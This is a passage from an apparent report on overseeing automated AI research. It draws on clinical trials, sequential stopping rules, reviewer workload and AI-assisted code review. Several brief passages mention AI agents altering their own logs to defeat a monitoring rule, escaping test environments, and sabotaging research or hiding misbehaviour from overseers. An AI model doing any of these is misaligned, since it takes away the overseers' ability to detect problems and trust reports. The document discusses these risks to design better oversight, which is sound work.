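Normally, staff copy data from a patient's records into a separate system and send them to the company, which combines and analyses them before reporting to the FDA. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Schell's *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, explained that data can now leave as soon as someone enters them in the original record. According to Becaris Publishing, software compares the data with preset criteria and sends only the relevant signals to the company and the FDA. Makary's examples of these signals were a fever, a hospital stay and a radiologist's new measurement of a tumour (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*).

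The FDA wants to use these signals to eliminate or minimise the gap between phases. Makary said in Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) that "dead time" makes up 45% of the period between a phase 1 trial and an application for approval, and blamed paperwork and other administrative tasks. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, thought the change could cut total trial time by as much as 20 to 40%. Neither estimate comes from a completed real-time trial. If both men meant the same period, Walsh's range would require removing between 44% and 89% of the dead time.

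The clearest safety benefit would be faster warnings. In Rennes, the regulator heard about the injuries after three days, and the US deadline for reporting a death like the one there is seven days. An FDA official who learned of a death within hours could order a clinical hold the same day. Until someone at the agency acts on a warning, however, it only provides monitoring.

The preset criteria also work best for harms that the company and the FDA have thought of in advance, so the agency is less likely to notice others. A small phase 2 trial would not have revealed torcetrapib's extra deaths, even with faster reporting.

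### Objections to deciding on live data

Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, welcomed the effort to reduce delays but doubted that the gap between phases is mostly wasted time. Companies use part of that time to correct errors in the data and to check whether something other than the drug affected the results. The two lawyers have often seen raw data that were misleading.

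The unconfirmed responses that led Pfizer to retract its figitumumab results support their point, because a real-time system could send such measurements straight to the regulator. Walsh, however, told reporters that the FDA is overloaded with data and asked whether it could make decisions with less. The agency might safely use less data to decide whether to look more closely at a trial, but moving a drug into a larger trial on less data would be riskier.

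Other objections concern who knows what, and who is responsible:

- In a blinded trial, the company does not know which patients received the drug. It is unclear how the FDA could discuss a signal with the company without giving this away.
- Repeated looks at incoming data can produce false alarms or false hope unless the statistical plan allows for them.
- The FDA would be doing work that normally belongs to a data monitoring committee, and the two might disagree.
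- If hospitals send data directly to the FDA, the agency could know more than the company that is legally responsible for the trial.

Walsh suggested that live data might eventually make some formal meetings with the FDA unnecessary. Tobolowsky and Valentine strongly opposed this, because in their experience meetings often resolve objections that data alone had not. They have a commercial interest, since they help clients deal with the FDA. Even so, live data cannot set criteria for the next trials in advance, as an end-of-phase 2 meeting can.

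Schell reported a more basic criticism from Sarah Moeller, a consultant on regulatory inspections, that sending data quickly does not ensure that they are accurate or that patients gave proper consent. Responding to such concerns, Paul Burton, Amgen's chief medical officer, said that patient safety and data integrity remain central, and described the study as a way to learn whether the approach can work credibly.

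### What became of the pilot

The two studies were supposed to lead to a larger pilot programme. In its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the FDA asked the public which interim milestones or checkpoints the pilot should include, how to judge the quality of decisions to continue or stop, and how to measure the time taken to detect and respond to a safety signal. These are the right questions, but the FDA had announced the goal of continuous trials before it had answers.

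The agency planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. Makary and Walsh both left soon after the announcement, and by early June no new champion for the project had emerged, according to Schell. The FDA also extended the comment deadline from May 29 to June 29, which left little time to read the comments before July. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that companies and academics wanted clearer aims, specific measures of success and a governance structure for the pilot.

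No participants seem to have been publicly announced in August. In *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* on November 3, Schell listed the year's federal initiatives on clinical trials. The entry on real-time trials covered the two original studies and the request for comments but named no participants chosen for the pilot, and Schell wrote that any time savings had yet to be demonstrated. The FDA did open a separate pilot on September 15 to speed up applications for first human trials.

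The real-time pilot may still go ahead, but the FDA's leadership is unsettled. On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's second term.

### Which functions survived

Merging the phases affected the five functions of a checkpoint differently. The table compares what remained with what regulators later added. Most of the additions are guidance, which companies usually follow but which is not legally binding.

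| Function | After the phases merged | What regulators added |
|---|---|---|
| Halt work | The automatic pause disappeared, but companies, ethics boards and regulators could still stop a trial | Stopping rules, and reviews between dose groups |
| Assemble evidence | Survived at approval, but results between phases could arrive piecemeal | Independent safety committees and faster reports |
| Compare with criteria | Survived at approval, but became optional when companies added cohorts | A justification and limits for each cohort, and comparisons of doses |
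| Release resources | The company could expand a trial in small steps instead of paying for a new one | Little beyond justifying the size of each cohort |
| Make someone responsible | The company and its investigators remained responsible | Named decision-makers for each increase in dose |

The formal approval decision survived best, because the law requires it. The parts of the old break between phases that depended on custom were easier to lose. When the phases were separate studies, enrolment stopped between them without a rule, because the first study had ended and the second had not begun. Once a trial could keep enrolling, someone had to specify what would stop it, who would look at the data and which doses to compare.

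Regulators added some of these rules too late. The European guideline came after the death in Rennes, and Amgen compared its two doses of sotorasib after patients had begun taking the higher one. A company that merges stages of AI research could avoid some of these delays by listing what each pause does before removing it. It would also need to have replacements in force before the pause is removed, especially any rule that stops work after a single serious event.

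## Stopping rules for work that is watched continuously

Someone who watches work as it happens can stop it between checkpoints. But the more often they check the results, the more likely they are to stop it because of a chance fluctuation. The FDA's real-time trials face this problem, and so would any system that checked an AI agent's output item by item. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s and can now limit false alarms to a chosen level, as long as people can define and count the harm they are looking for.

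### Why looking often is not free

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and the drug does nothing. The two groups will still differ a little by chance. Researchers who test at the usual 5% level accept a 5% probability of mistaking such a difference for a real effect. That figure holds only if they test the data once. If they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, each test gives them another chance to make that mistake.

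The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course notes, gives the false-alarm rate for evenly spaced looks at the 5% level:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Five tests on separate sets of data would give a false-alarm rate of 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵). The rate here is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Even so, someone who never stops looking will eventually see a significant result.

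*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) uses a simulated trial to show how easily this happens. Both groups had the same 30% chance of success. With 143 people in each group, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. With 142 in each group, the difference was not significant. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were so much larger that it was no longer close to significant.

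The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look. In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated that testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten planned looks would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

### Group sequential designs

An interim analysis is a planned look at a trial's data before the trial ends, with rules for when to stop. In a group sequential design, researchers decide in advance how many looks to take and what result would stop the trial at each one, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

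Statisticians usually express a trial's result as a z-score, which measures how far it is from "no effect" relative to the variation expected by chance. If they analyze the data only once, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. In a trial testing whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had the virus after 363 births, which gave a z-score of 4.03.

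Stuart Pocock proposed using the same z-score limit at every look. For five looks the limit is 2.41, which makes the last test much stricter than an ordinary one. A trial that finished with a z-score of 2.2 would fail, although it would have passed if nobody had looked early. Pocock now recommends against the method.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming instead made the limits very strict at first and relaxed them as data accumulated. For five looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*):

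| Look | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Early results warrant this caution because they rest on few events, the first patients may differ from later ones, and staff may still be learning the protocol. O'Brien-Fleming limits also add little to the maximum sample size, because the final limit is close to the usual 1.96. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated the experiments that companies run to compare two versions of a website or app. In those simulations, adding one interim look with these limits raised the maximum sample size by no more than 3.8%.

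Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, when the finished trial would be unlikely to show a significant effect. They typically consider stopping if they estimate that probability to be below 10 or 20%. A trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21% of patients in each group had recovered well. Stopping for futility doesn't add false alarms, but it can end a trial of a treatment that works. Product developers might find such a rule useful, since their gates often fail to stop weak projects.

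### Spending an error budget

A fixed schedule of reviews is hard to keep. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a trial that tested whether the drug propranolol prevented deaths after a heart attack. The trial's monitoring board planned seven reviews with O'Brien-Fleming limits. At the sixth, the z-score was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early.

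Critics later pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar, while the limits assumed an equal number of deaths between meetings. It was also unclear what the limits would have been if the board had wanted an extra meeting. DeMets and Lan had developed a more flexible method in response to this experience. Researchers decide in advance how much of the permitted false-alarm rate they may use up by each point in the trial. They can then choose when to look at the data as the trial proceeds.

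The most popular version spends very little at first. If *t* is the share of the planned data that has arrived, and the budget for wrongly declaring a benefit is 2.5%, the amount spent by then is:

spent(*t*) = 2 × (1 − Φ(2.24 / √*t*))

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The University of Washington notes apply the formula to a trial that expects 200 deaths:

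| Deaths so far | Share of planned data | Budget spent | Limit for the z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 29% | 0.003% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 55% | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 100% | 2.5% | 1.97 |

A board could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks whenever the result approached the limit. DeMets and Lan report that doing this deliberately can at worst double the false-alarm rate, but makes little difference with the usual spending formulas.

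### Who acts on the result

When a large trial's interim results cross a limit, a data monitoring committee decides whether to recommend stopping. The committee typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors and at least one statistician, and meets once or twice a year to examine the results. The investigators do not see these results, because knowing which treatment was ahead could change how they recruited or treated patients. The committee can't stop the trial itself, but sponsors almost always accept its advice, according to the University of Washington notes.

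The committee uses its judgement as well as the limits. In the propranolol trial, members discussed whether stopping early would leave doctors unsure how long to prescribe the drug, since the evidence covered about three years. They decided the public needed the result. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating most limits as guidance a committee can overrule.

*Early termination of drug trials* (Jensen and Hampton, 2007) explains that committees usually require less certainty to stop for harm than for benefit. The phase 3 trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, shows why. It was supposed to follow two groups of about 7,500 patients each for an average of four and a half years (American College of Cardiology, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*, 2010). The committee recommended stopping when the median follow-up had reached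 550 days, about a third of the planned average. By then, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group.

A rough z-score for that difference is 2.7 (31 / √133). With a third of the data, an O'Brien-Fleming limit would be about 3.5, so a committee that applied it strictly to harm would have let the trial continue. If excess deaths had continued at the same rate, there would have been about 90 by the planned end in 2009.

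Pfizer's managers had not seen any of this. The company's chief executive promoted torcetrapib to investors on Thursday, November 30, 2006, and said he hoped for FDA approval the following year. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reported that the committee, which reviewed the data every month, called on Friday evening to recommend stopping. Pfizer's senior leaders held a conference call at 8 a.m. on Saturday and within three hours decided to stop. The company began notifying about 100 hospitals and clinics that afternoon and announced shortly after 9 p.m. that it was abandoning the drug.

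Monthly reviews found the harm, though no phase was due to end that weekend. A committee with no stake in the drug then judged the evidence. Its role was similar to that of the new decision-maker who reduced executives' bias in Boulding and colleagues' experiments.

The timing still depended on judgement. A month earlier, the committee had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). A few deaths can change whether a trial stops. With five fewer deaths on torcetrapib, the rough z-score would have been 2.3. Jensen and Hampton defend the committee for waiting until it was reasonably confident, and point out that even the final difference could have been chance. They also warn that large trials can't avoid delays in getting data to a committee, so they want small committees that can confer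 quickly.

### Testing after every item

Error spending still requires an estimate of how much data a trial will produce, but an automated research loop may have no planned end. An anytime-valid test needs no such estimate. It allows a check after every observation, for as long as the work continues, and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains these tests as bets. Suppose a team tolerates defects in 5% of an agent's outputs and fears that the real rate is 20%. A reviewer starts with a score of 1 and bets against the 5% rate. After each item, the reviewer multiplies the score by the probability of that result at the feared rate, divided by its probability at the tolerated rate:

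- for a defect, 0.20 / 0.05 = 4
- for a clean item, 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.842

If the real rate is 5%, the bet is fair. The average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the reviewer can't expect to gain no matter when they stop. A high score is therefore evidence that the rate is above 5%.

Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, shows how high the score has to be. If the tolerated rate is the true one, the probability that the score *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. In symbols, where *M*ₜ is the score after *t* items and sup means the highest level over the whole run:

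P(supₜ *M*ₜ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, α is 0.05 and the threshold is 20. Suppose the reviewer stops as soon as the score reaches 20, which happens with probability *p*. Those cases alone contribute at least 20*p* to the average score. Because the bet is fair, the average cannot exceed 1, so *p* cannot exceed 1/20.

Here is the score if the third, sixth and ninth items have defects:

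| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Score | 0.84 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 22.8 |

The score passes 20 at the ninth item, so work halts. If the third defect had come one item later, the score would have been about 19.2 and work would have continued. A fourth defect by item 18 would then have halted it.

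An ordinary test at the 5% level would have reacted sooner. Two defects in the first seven items are already significant if the reviewer tests only once, at that point, but the score would be only 6.8. The reviewer has to wait for more evidence to be able to check the score after every item. If the real defect rate were 20%, the average number of items checked before the halt would be between 21 and 31.

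The score often jumps past the threshold of 20 instead of landing on it, so the real false-alarm rate is below 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use a slightly lower threshold and still keep the rate within 5%. The threshold can be lower still if the reviewer commits to a maximum number of items, but monitoring beyond that number may break the guarantee.

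### When the agent changes

The test in this example assumes a constant defect rate, which is a serious limitation for AI agents. Every clean item lowers the score, so a long record of good work makes the test slow to react if the agent gets worse. After 100 items with five defects, the score would be about 0.00008. If the defect rate then rose to 20%, the test would need about four times as many items to trigger a halt as it would from a score of 1.

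The reviewer could reset the score to 1 every week, but each week would then have its own chance of a false alarm. At 5% a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 93%. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would keep the yearly chance to about 5%, but each halt would need more evidence.

A research agent changes its experiments all the time, and *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality alone does not justify changing the later experiment or the betting rule. The guarantee can hold if the definition of a defect and its tolerated rate still apply to the new work, but someone has to check that they do.

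### Where these rules suit automated research

All these methods require people to define the harm before they see the data. DeMets and Lan make this a basic requirement for interim analysis. If a reviewer decides what counts as a defect only after reading an output, they can produce a false alarm or suppress a real one, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

The measurements must also be trustworthy. If an AI checker missed half of the defects in the worked example, a real defect rate of 20% would look like 10%. The score tends to drift down at 10%, so the rule might never halt the work. An agent that could alter its own logs could cause the same failure deliberately.

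Finally, someone must have a duty to act. Pfizer stopped its trial within a day because the committee knew whom to call and the company was prepared to accept the committee's advice. For software, a company can also make the run pause automatically when the score reaches the threshold, and a person then decides whether it resumes.

Some parts of automated research can meet all these conditions. A company can count code changes that fail an established test, attempts to open blocked websites, or edits to files that the agent may not touch, using software outside the agent's control to record them. A score like the one above suits occasional minor faults. More serious events, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, should halt the work the first time they happen, as under the European rule on serious reactions in healthy volunteers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*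 (2026) describes automated monitoring of the company's internal AI traffic for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents, so that people can step in before an incident escalates.

Experiments with a fixed score can meet the conditions too, but they need protection from the related error of mistaking chance results for improvements. If an agent tried 100 useless changes in a night and tested each at the 5% level, about five would look like improvements. Autoresearch requires even less evidence, since the agent can keep a change after a single better score. Repeating the successful experiments with different random settings, and testing the final model on data the agent has never used, would expose many of the false gains.

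Open-ended findings are much harder to monitor this way. Nobody can list in advance every way that a new result might be wrong or dangerous. When NORA used an incomplete map of buildings in its flood study, a count of failed commands or invented data would have stayed at zero. A company could count how often experts reject an agent's findings, but the experts would first have to read them, and a rejection rate for last month's topic may not apply to this month's. Averages are also a poor measure of rare discoveries with large consequences. One finding that shows how to break into widely used software could matter more than a thousand other sound findings, but a stopping rule based on defects would count it as defect-free.

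## How much work reviewers can judge

Software can count faults defined in advance, but a person has to read and understand an open-ended finding to judge it. AI agents can produce findings much faster than people can read them. How far reviewers fall behind depends on how fast the agents work, how much time passes between reviews and how long each decision takes.

### The arithmetic of unreviewed work

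Suppose a team runs 10 experiments a week and submits its work for review every 13 weeks. It gets a decision two weeks later, a delay called the review latency. If the team keeps working while it waits, its unreviewed work peaks just before the decision arrives:

unreviewed work = output rate × (review interval + review latency)

Here the peak is 10 × (13 + 2), or 150 experiments. If AI agents make the team eight times as fast and the reviews stay the same, the peak rises to 1,200.

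More frequent reviews cannot bring it back to 150. At 80 experiments a week, the interval and latency together would have to be under 1.9 weeks (150 / 80), but the latency alone is two weeks. Even if the team submitted its work every day, it would run 160 experiments while it waited for each decision. Either the reviewers have to decide faster, or the team has to stop work until they decide.

The team could run 150 experiments in just under two weeks, then stop for two weeks until the decision came. Even with these stops, it would average 39 experiments a week, almost four times its original pace. The reviewers would have a harder time, because they would get a batch of 150 about every four weeks instead of a batch of 130 every 13 weeks.

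This arithmetic counts every experiment equally, but many need little attention. Someone reviewing a loop like autoresearch could look only at the changes it kept, but would also need to know how many attempts had failed, to allow for lucky results.

### Why a busy reviewer falls behind

Latency depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one reviewer can judge an average of 20 items a day, items arrive at random times, and some take longer to judge than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of days from an item's arrival to a decision is 1 / (20 − average arrivals per day), as long as fewer than 20 arrive a day on average.

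| Items arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 day |
| 15 | 0.2 day |
| 19 | 1 day |
| 25 | Grows without limit |

When a reviewer's load rises from 10 items a day to 19, the work less than doubles, but each item takes ten times as long to get a decision. This is because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a difficult item or a busy morning. At 25 items a day, the backlog grows by five a day and reaches 100 after 20 working days.

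The reviewer could clear all 25 items by working less carefully, spending about 19 minutes on each in an eight-hour day instead of the 24 they could spend on each of 20. A manager who tracked only the backlog would not notice the change.

### Less comment on more code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this strain in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To propose a change to a project, a programmer submits a "pull request". Other people can review the change and comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the project. The study covered 2,135 projects from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

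Some AI tools leave a signature in the code's history, which let Bodkin and colleagues trace AI use in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. The true share must be higher because many tools leave no signature. By then, the median regular contributor was submitting about 17,700 lines of code a quarter, up 183% from about 6,300 in early 2024.

The researchers separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The table shows how often a person other than the author reviewed a merged change, and how many comments people made on the changes they reviewed.

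| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People outside the high-volume group still had most of their changes reviewed, but reviewers made less than half as many comments per line, partly because the changes were larger. The study's figures imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 where the researchers detected no AI, and to 770 where they did. Comments per reviewed change also fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, whether or not the researchers detected AI.

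Fewer comments do not necessarily mean worse review. The code may have improved, or AI reviewers may have raised the obvious points first. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which people rarely comment on.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in comments is due to AI. Comments fell on changes both with and without detected AI use, which undetected use could explain. But comments on changes without detected AI use had already fallen by 28% by October 2025, when only about 3% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Either the researchers missed a lot of AI use, or something else was also reducing comments.

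The comment figures are more robust than the review rates. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, comments per line still fell by 48% where the researchers detected no AI and by 64% where they did. But the review rate for high-volume accounts in June 2026 was 44% in these projects, compared with 20% in the full sample, so most of its apparent drop came from a change in which projects were in the sample. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors also removes the gap in review rates between changes with and without detected AI.

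The study measured attention but did not count the errors that got through. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which participation in code review helped predict defects after release, so a real loss of attention would matter. Evidence from inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. For example, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### How developers oversee their agents

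For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits for the agents, planned tasks with them and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agents work, and most never looked through an agent's reasoning while the agent ran.

Reviewers spent more effort on agent-written code than on their own because they had not written it and there was so much of it. When they asked an agent to fix a problem, some felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They could therefore end up reviewing the same work several times.

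To cope, they took shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output, explanations and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

The shortcut with tests is reasonable if the tests are good. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as the code. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because that is where the reviewer depends on it most and is least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

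Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes. That is a sensible use of limited attention, as long as nobody later builds something important on the prototype.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their study cannot show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' company, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Agents can now work for much longer, so reviewers who skim the final output may miss more.

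The fourth shortcut is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it enough. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and showed less automation bias. Requiring a signature may therefore help, but only if the signer expects to have to explain the decision.

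Making reviewers accountable cannot make up for knowledge they lack. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. The result may not apply to experts, but it suggests that letting agents do the work can leave junior researchers less able to review that work later.

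### Approval from outside the team

If reviewers lack knowledge of the work, sending it to a more senior group may not help. Many companies require a change advisory board or senior manager to approve significant software changes. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, examined whether such approval makes releases safer.

Almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, answered the survey behind DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). DORA grouped them by how often they released software, how long each change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how long recovery took. The lowest group, 12% of the sample, typically released software every one to six months. Between 46% and 60% of its changes caused problems, compared with no more than 15% in the other groups.

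Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if their organisation required this kind of outside approval. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation, which the survey data supported, is that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them in large, riskier batches.

The 2.6 figure overstates the case against outside approval. Two of DORA's four measures concern speed, and waiting for approval takes time, so some of the association is almost inevitable. Frequent failures may also lead an organisation to add approvals. Large companies generally had worse results, and DORA thinks heavy procedures are one of several reasons. The same people reported both their procedures and their results.

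The finding on failed changes matters more for safety, but a survey like this could miss a modest benefit. DORA also describes its earlier research inconsistently. One sentence, read literally, links heavier approval to fewer failures.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes at financial firms and found another reason to doubt these boards. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the boards approved over 90% of major changes in 2019, and some firms' boards had rejected none. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA suggested the boards may act more like "flight control", coordinating changes instead of testing whether they are sound.

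A high approval rate does not prove that a board is useless, just as a high pass rate did not prove that the FDA's final review was lenient. According to Pinsent Masons, 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, so even a perfect board would have approved most of them. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their changes. The FCA found that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management, although it questioned how much some boards contributed.

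The FCA's figures support smaller batches. Major changes were more than twice as likely to cause an incident as changes in general, 1.6% of which caused one. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to keep reviewing changes, with a colleague approving each one during development and automated tests catching errors early. Teams would flag high-risk changes for closer examination, and boards would focus on business decisions that need senior approval.

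The same approach could reduce delays in AI research, since a colleague who knows the project can judge a small change without waiting for a meeting. But the colleague can still review only a limited number of changes a day. DORA's evidence also comes from commercial software, where a team can often reverse a failed release.

### When AI checks the work

AI tools could do some of the reviewing. In the earlier example, 25 items a day were too many for one reviewer. If an AI tool cleared 15 of them as routine, the reviewer would get the other 10 and could again decide in 0.1 day on average. But some of those 15 may contain serious errors that no person would see.

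An AI reviewer can catch many errors if it makes different mistakes from the system it reviews. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 100 of which are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. Ten wrong results get through. If half of the errors instead come from a misconception that the reviewer shares, it misses all 50 of them. It catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 wrong results get through. Even with a second reviewer, at least 50 would get through if it had the same misconception.

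One remedy is to check the work differently, for example by repeating an experiment or testing the findings on new data. People could also review a random sample of what the AI reviewer has cleared, because they might never discover the misconception if they looked only at the items it flagged.

In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) tried to make a large body of AI-written research easier to oversee. They worked with papers from the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which began running on February 12, 2026, and produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. If an expert needed half a working day to judge each paper, 166 would take 83 working days.

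Their tool maps the papers by topic, shows their review scores and groups their weaknesses, so a researcher can choose what to read. Among the first 103 papers, low-scoring ones more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, left out related work or lacked statistical checks. A person could use such a pattern to fix a fault in the system that produced the papers, instead of finding the same fault in each paper.

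The review scores came from another automated system, PaperReview.ai. About 76% of them were between 5 and 6, so they offer little help in choosing among most of the papers. If the automated reviewer misses a type of error, the map won't show it either. Pal and Mueller say that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors in the research, and that their tool does not replace expert review.

Some researchers already depend on AI review. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that they had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read the output of one Astra model. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone can prove the review is adequate. That is a high standard, since nobody has proved that human review is adequate either. It would be fairer to test people and AI reviewers on the same known errors, then use each where it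 does better.

### Measuring what gets past reviewers

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. The table lists six that are relevant to oversight and one weakness of each.

| Measure | What a company would record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | How often safeguards catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research | AI systems may behave differently in real work |
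| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output and on other tasks | Hours do not show how closely people read |
| Defects in AI output | How many outputs have defects, how people reviewed them and when someone found the defects | Undiscovered defects do not count |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Successful concealment looks like good behaviour |
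| Permissions | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Approval may be careless |

Of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend for tracking oversight, the record of defects comes closest to measuring whether review works, because a company could compare outputs that received different kinds of review. It would also take the most effort. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but scientists may disagree about what counts as a defect in a paper, and some defects are found years later.

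Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, which could help a company estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Suppose it hid 20 flaws in its agents' work and the reviewers found 12, or 60%. If they also found 30 real flaws, there were probably about 50 (30 / 0.6), and the reviewers missed about 20. The estimate depends on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure when the real ones may include mistakes nobody has thought of.

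Combining measures can also reveal a problem that a single measure would miss. For example, Chan and colleagues would be concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased.

### Comprehension audits

A team can have good figures without understanding its research. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test for understanding by questioning the people responsible for a piece of research. Auditors would study the work before telling the team about the audit, then schedule a meeting too soon for the team to learn the material first. In the meeting, which would last up to about 90 minutes, team members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it.

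The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for its decisions, and be familiar with its results and how it analysed them. It would not have to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what researchers in the field already know. No one person would need to answer every question, but somebody on the team would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

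| Outcome | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can adequately explain each important aspect | Work continues, perhaps with recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less important part, or a key person has recently left | The team has a deadline to close the gap, and auditors check again |
| Failure | The team does not understand something important | Development and any release that depends on the work stop until auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap |
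| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

If a unit failed repeatedly, the company would suspend its authority to release work. The unit would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline for failing, which should make them more willing to admit what they do not know.

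Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team that fails an audit. The team's software tests many versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. A person had reviewed every change, and the code had passed its automated tests. The team's leader tells the auditors that the software ignores runs that end early, but it actually fills in their missing scores with the median from completed runs, so a broken version could be ranked first. Nobody in the meeting knows whether that has happened.

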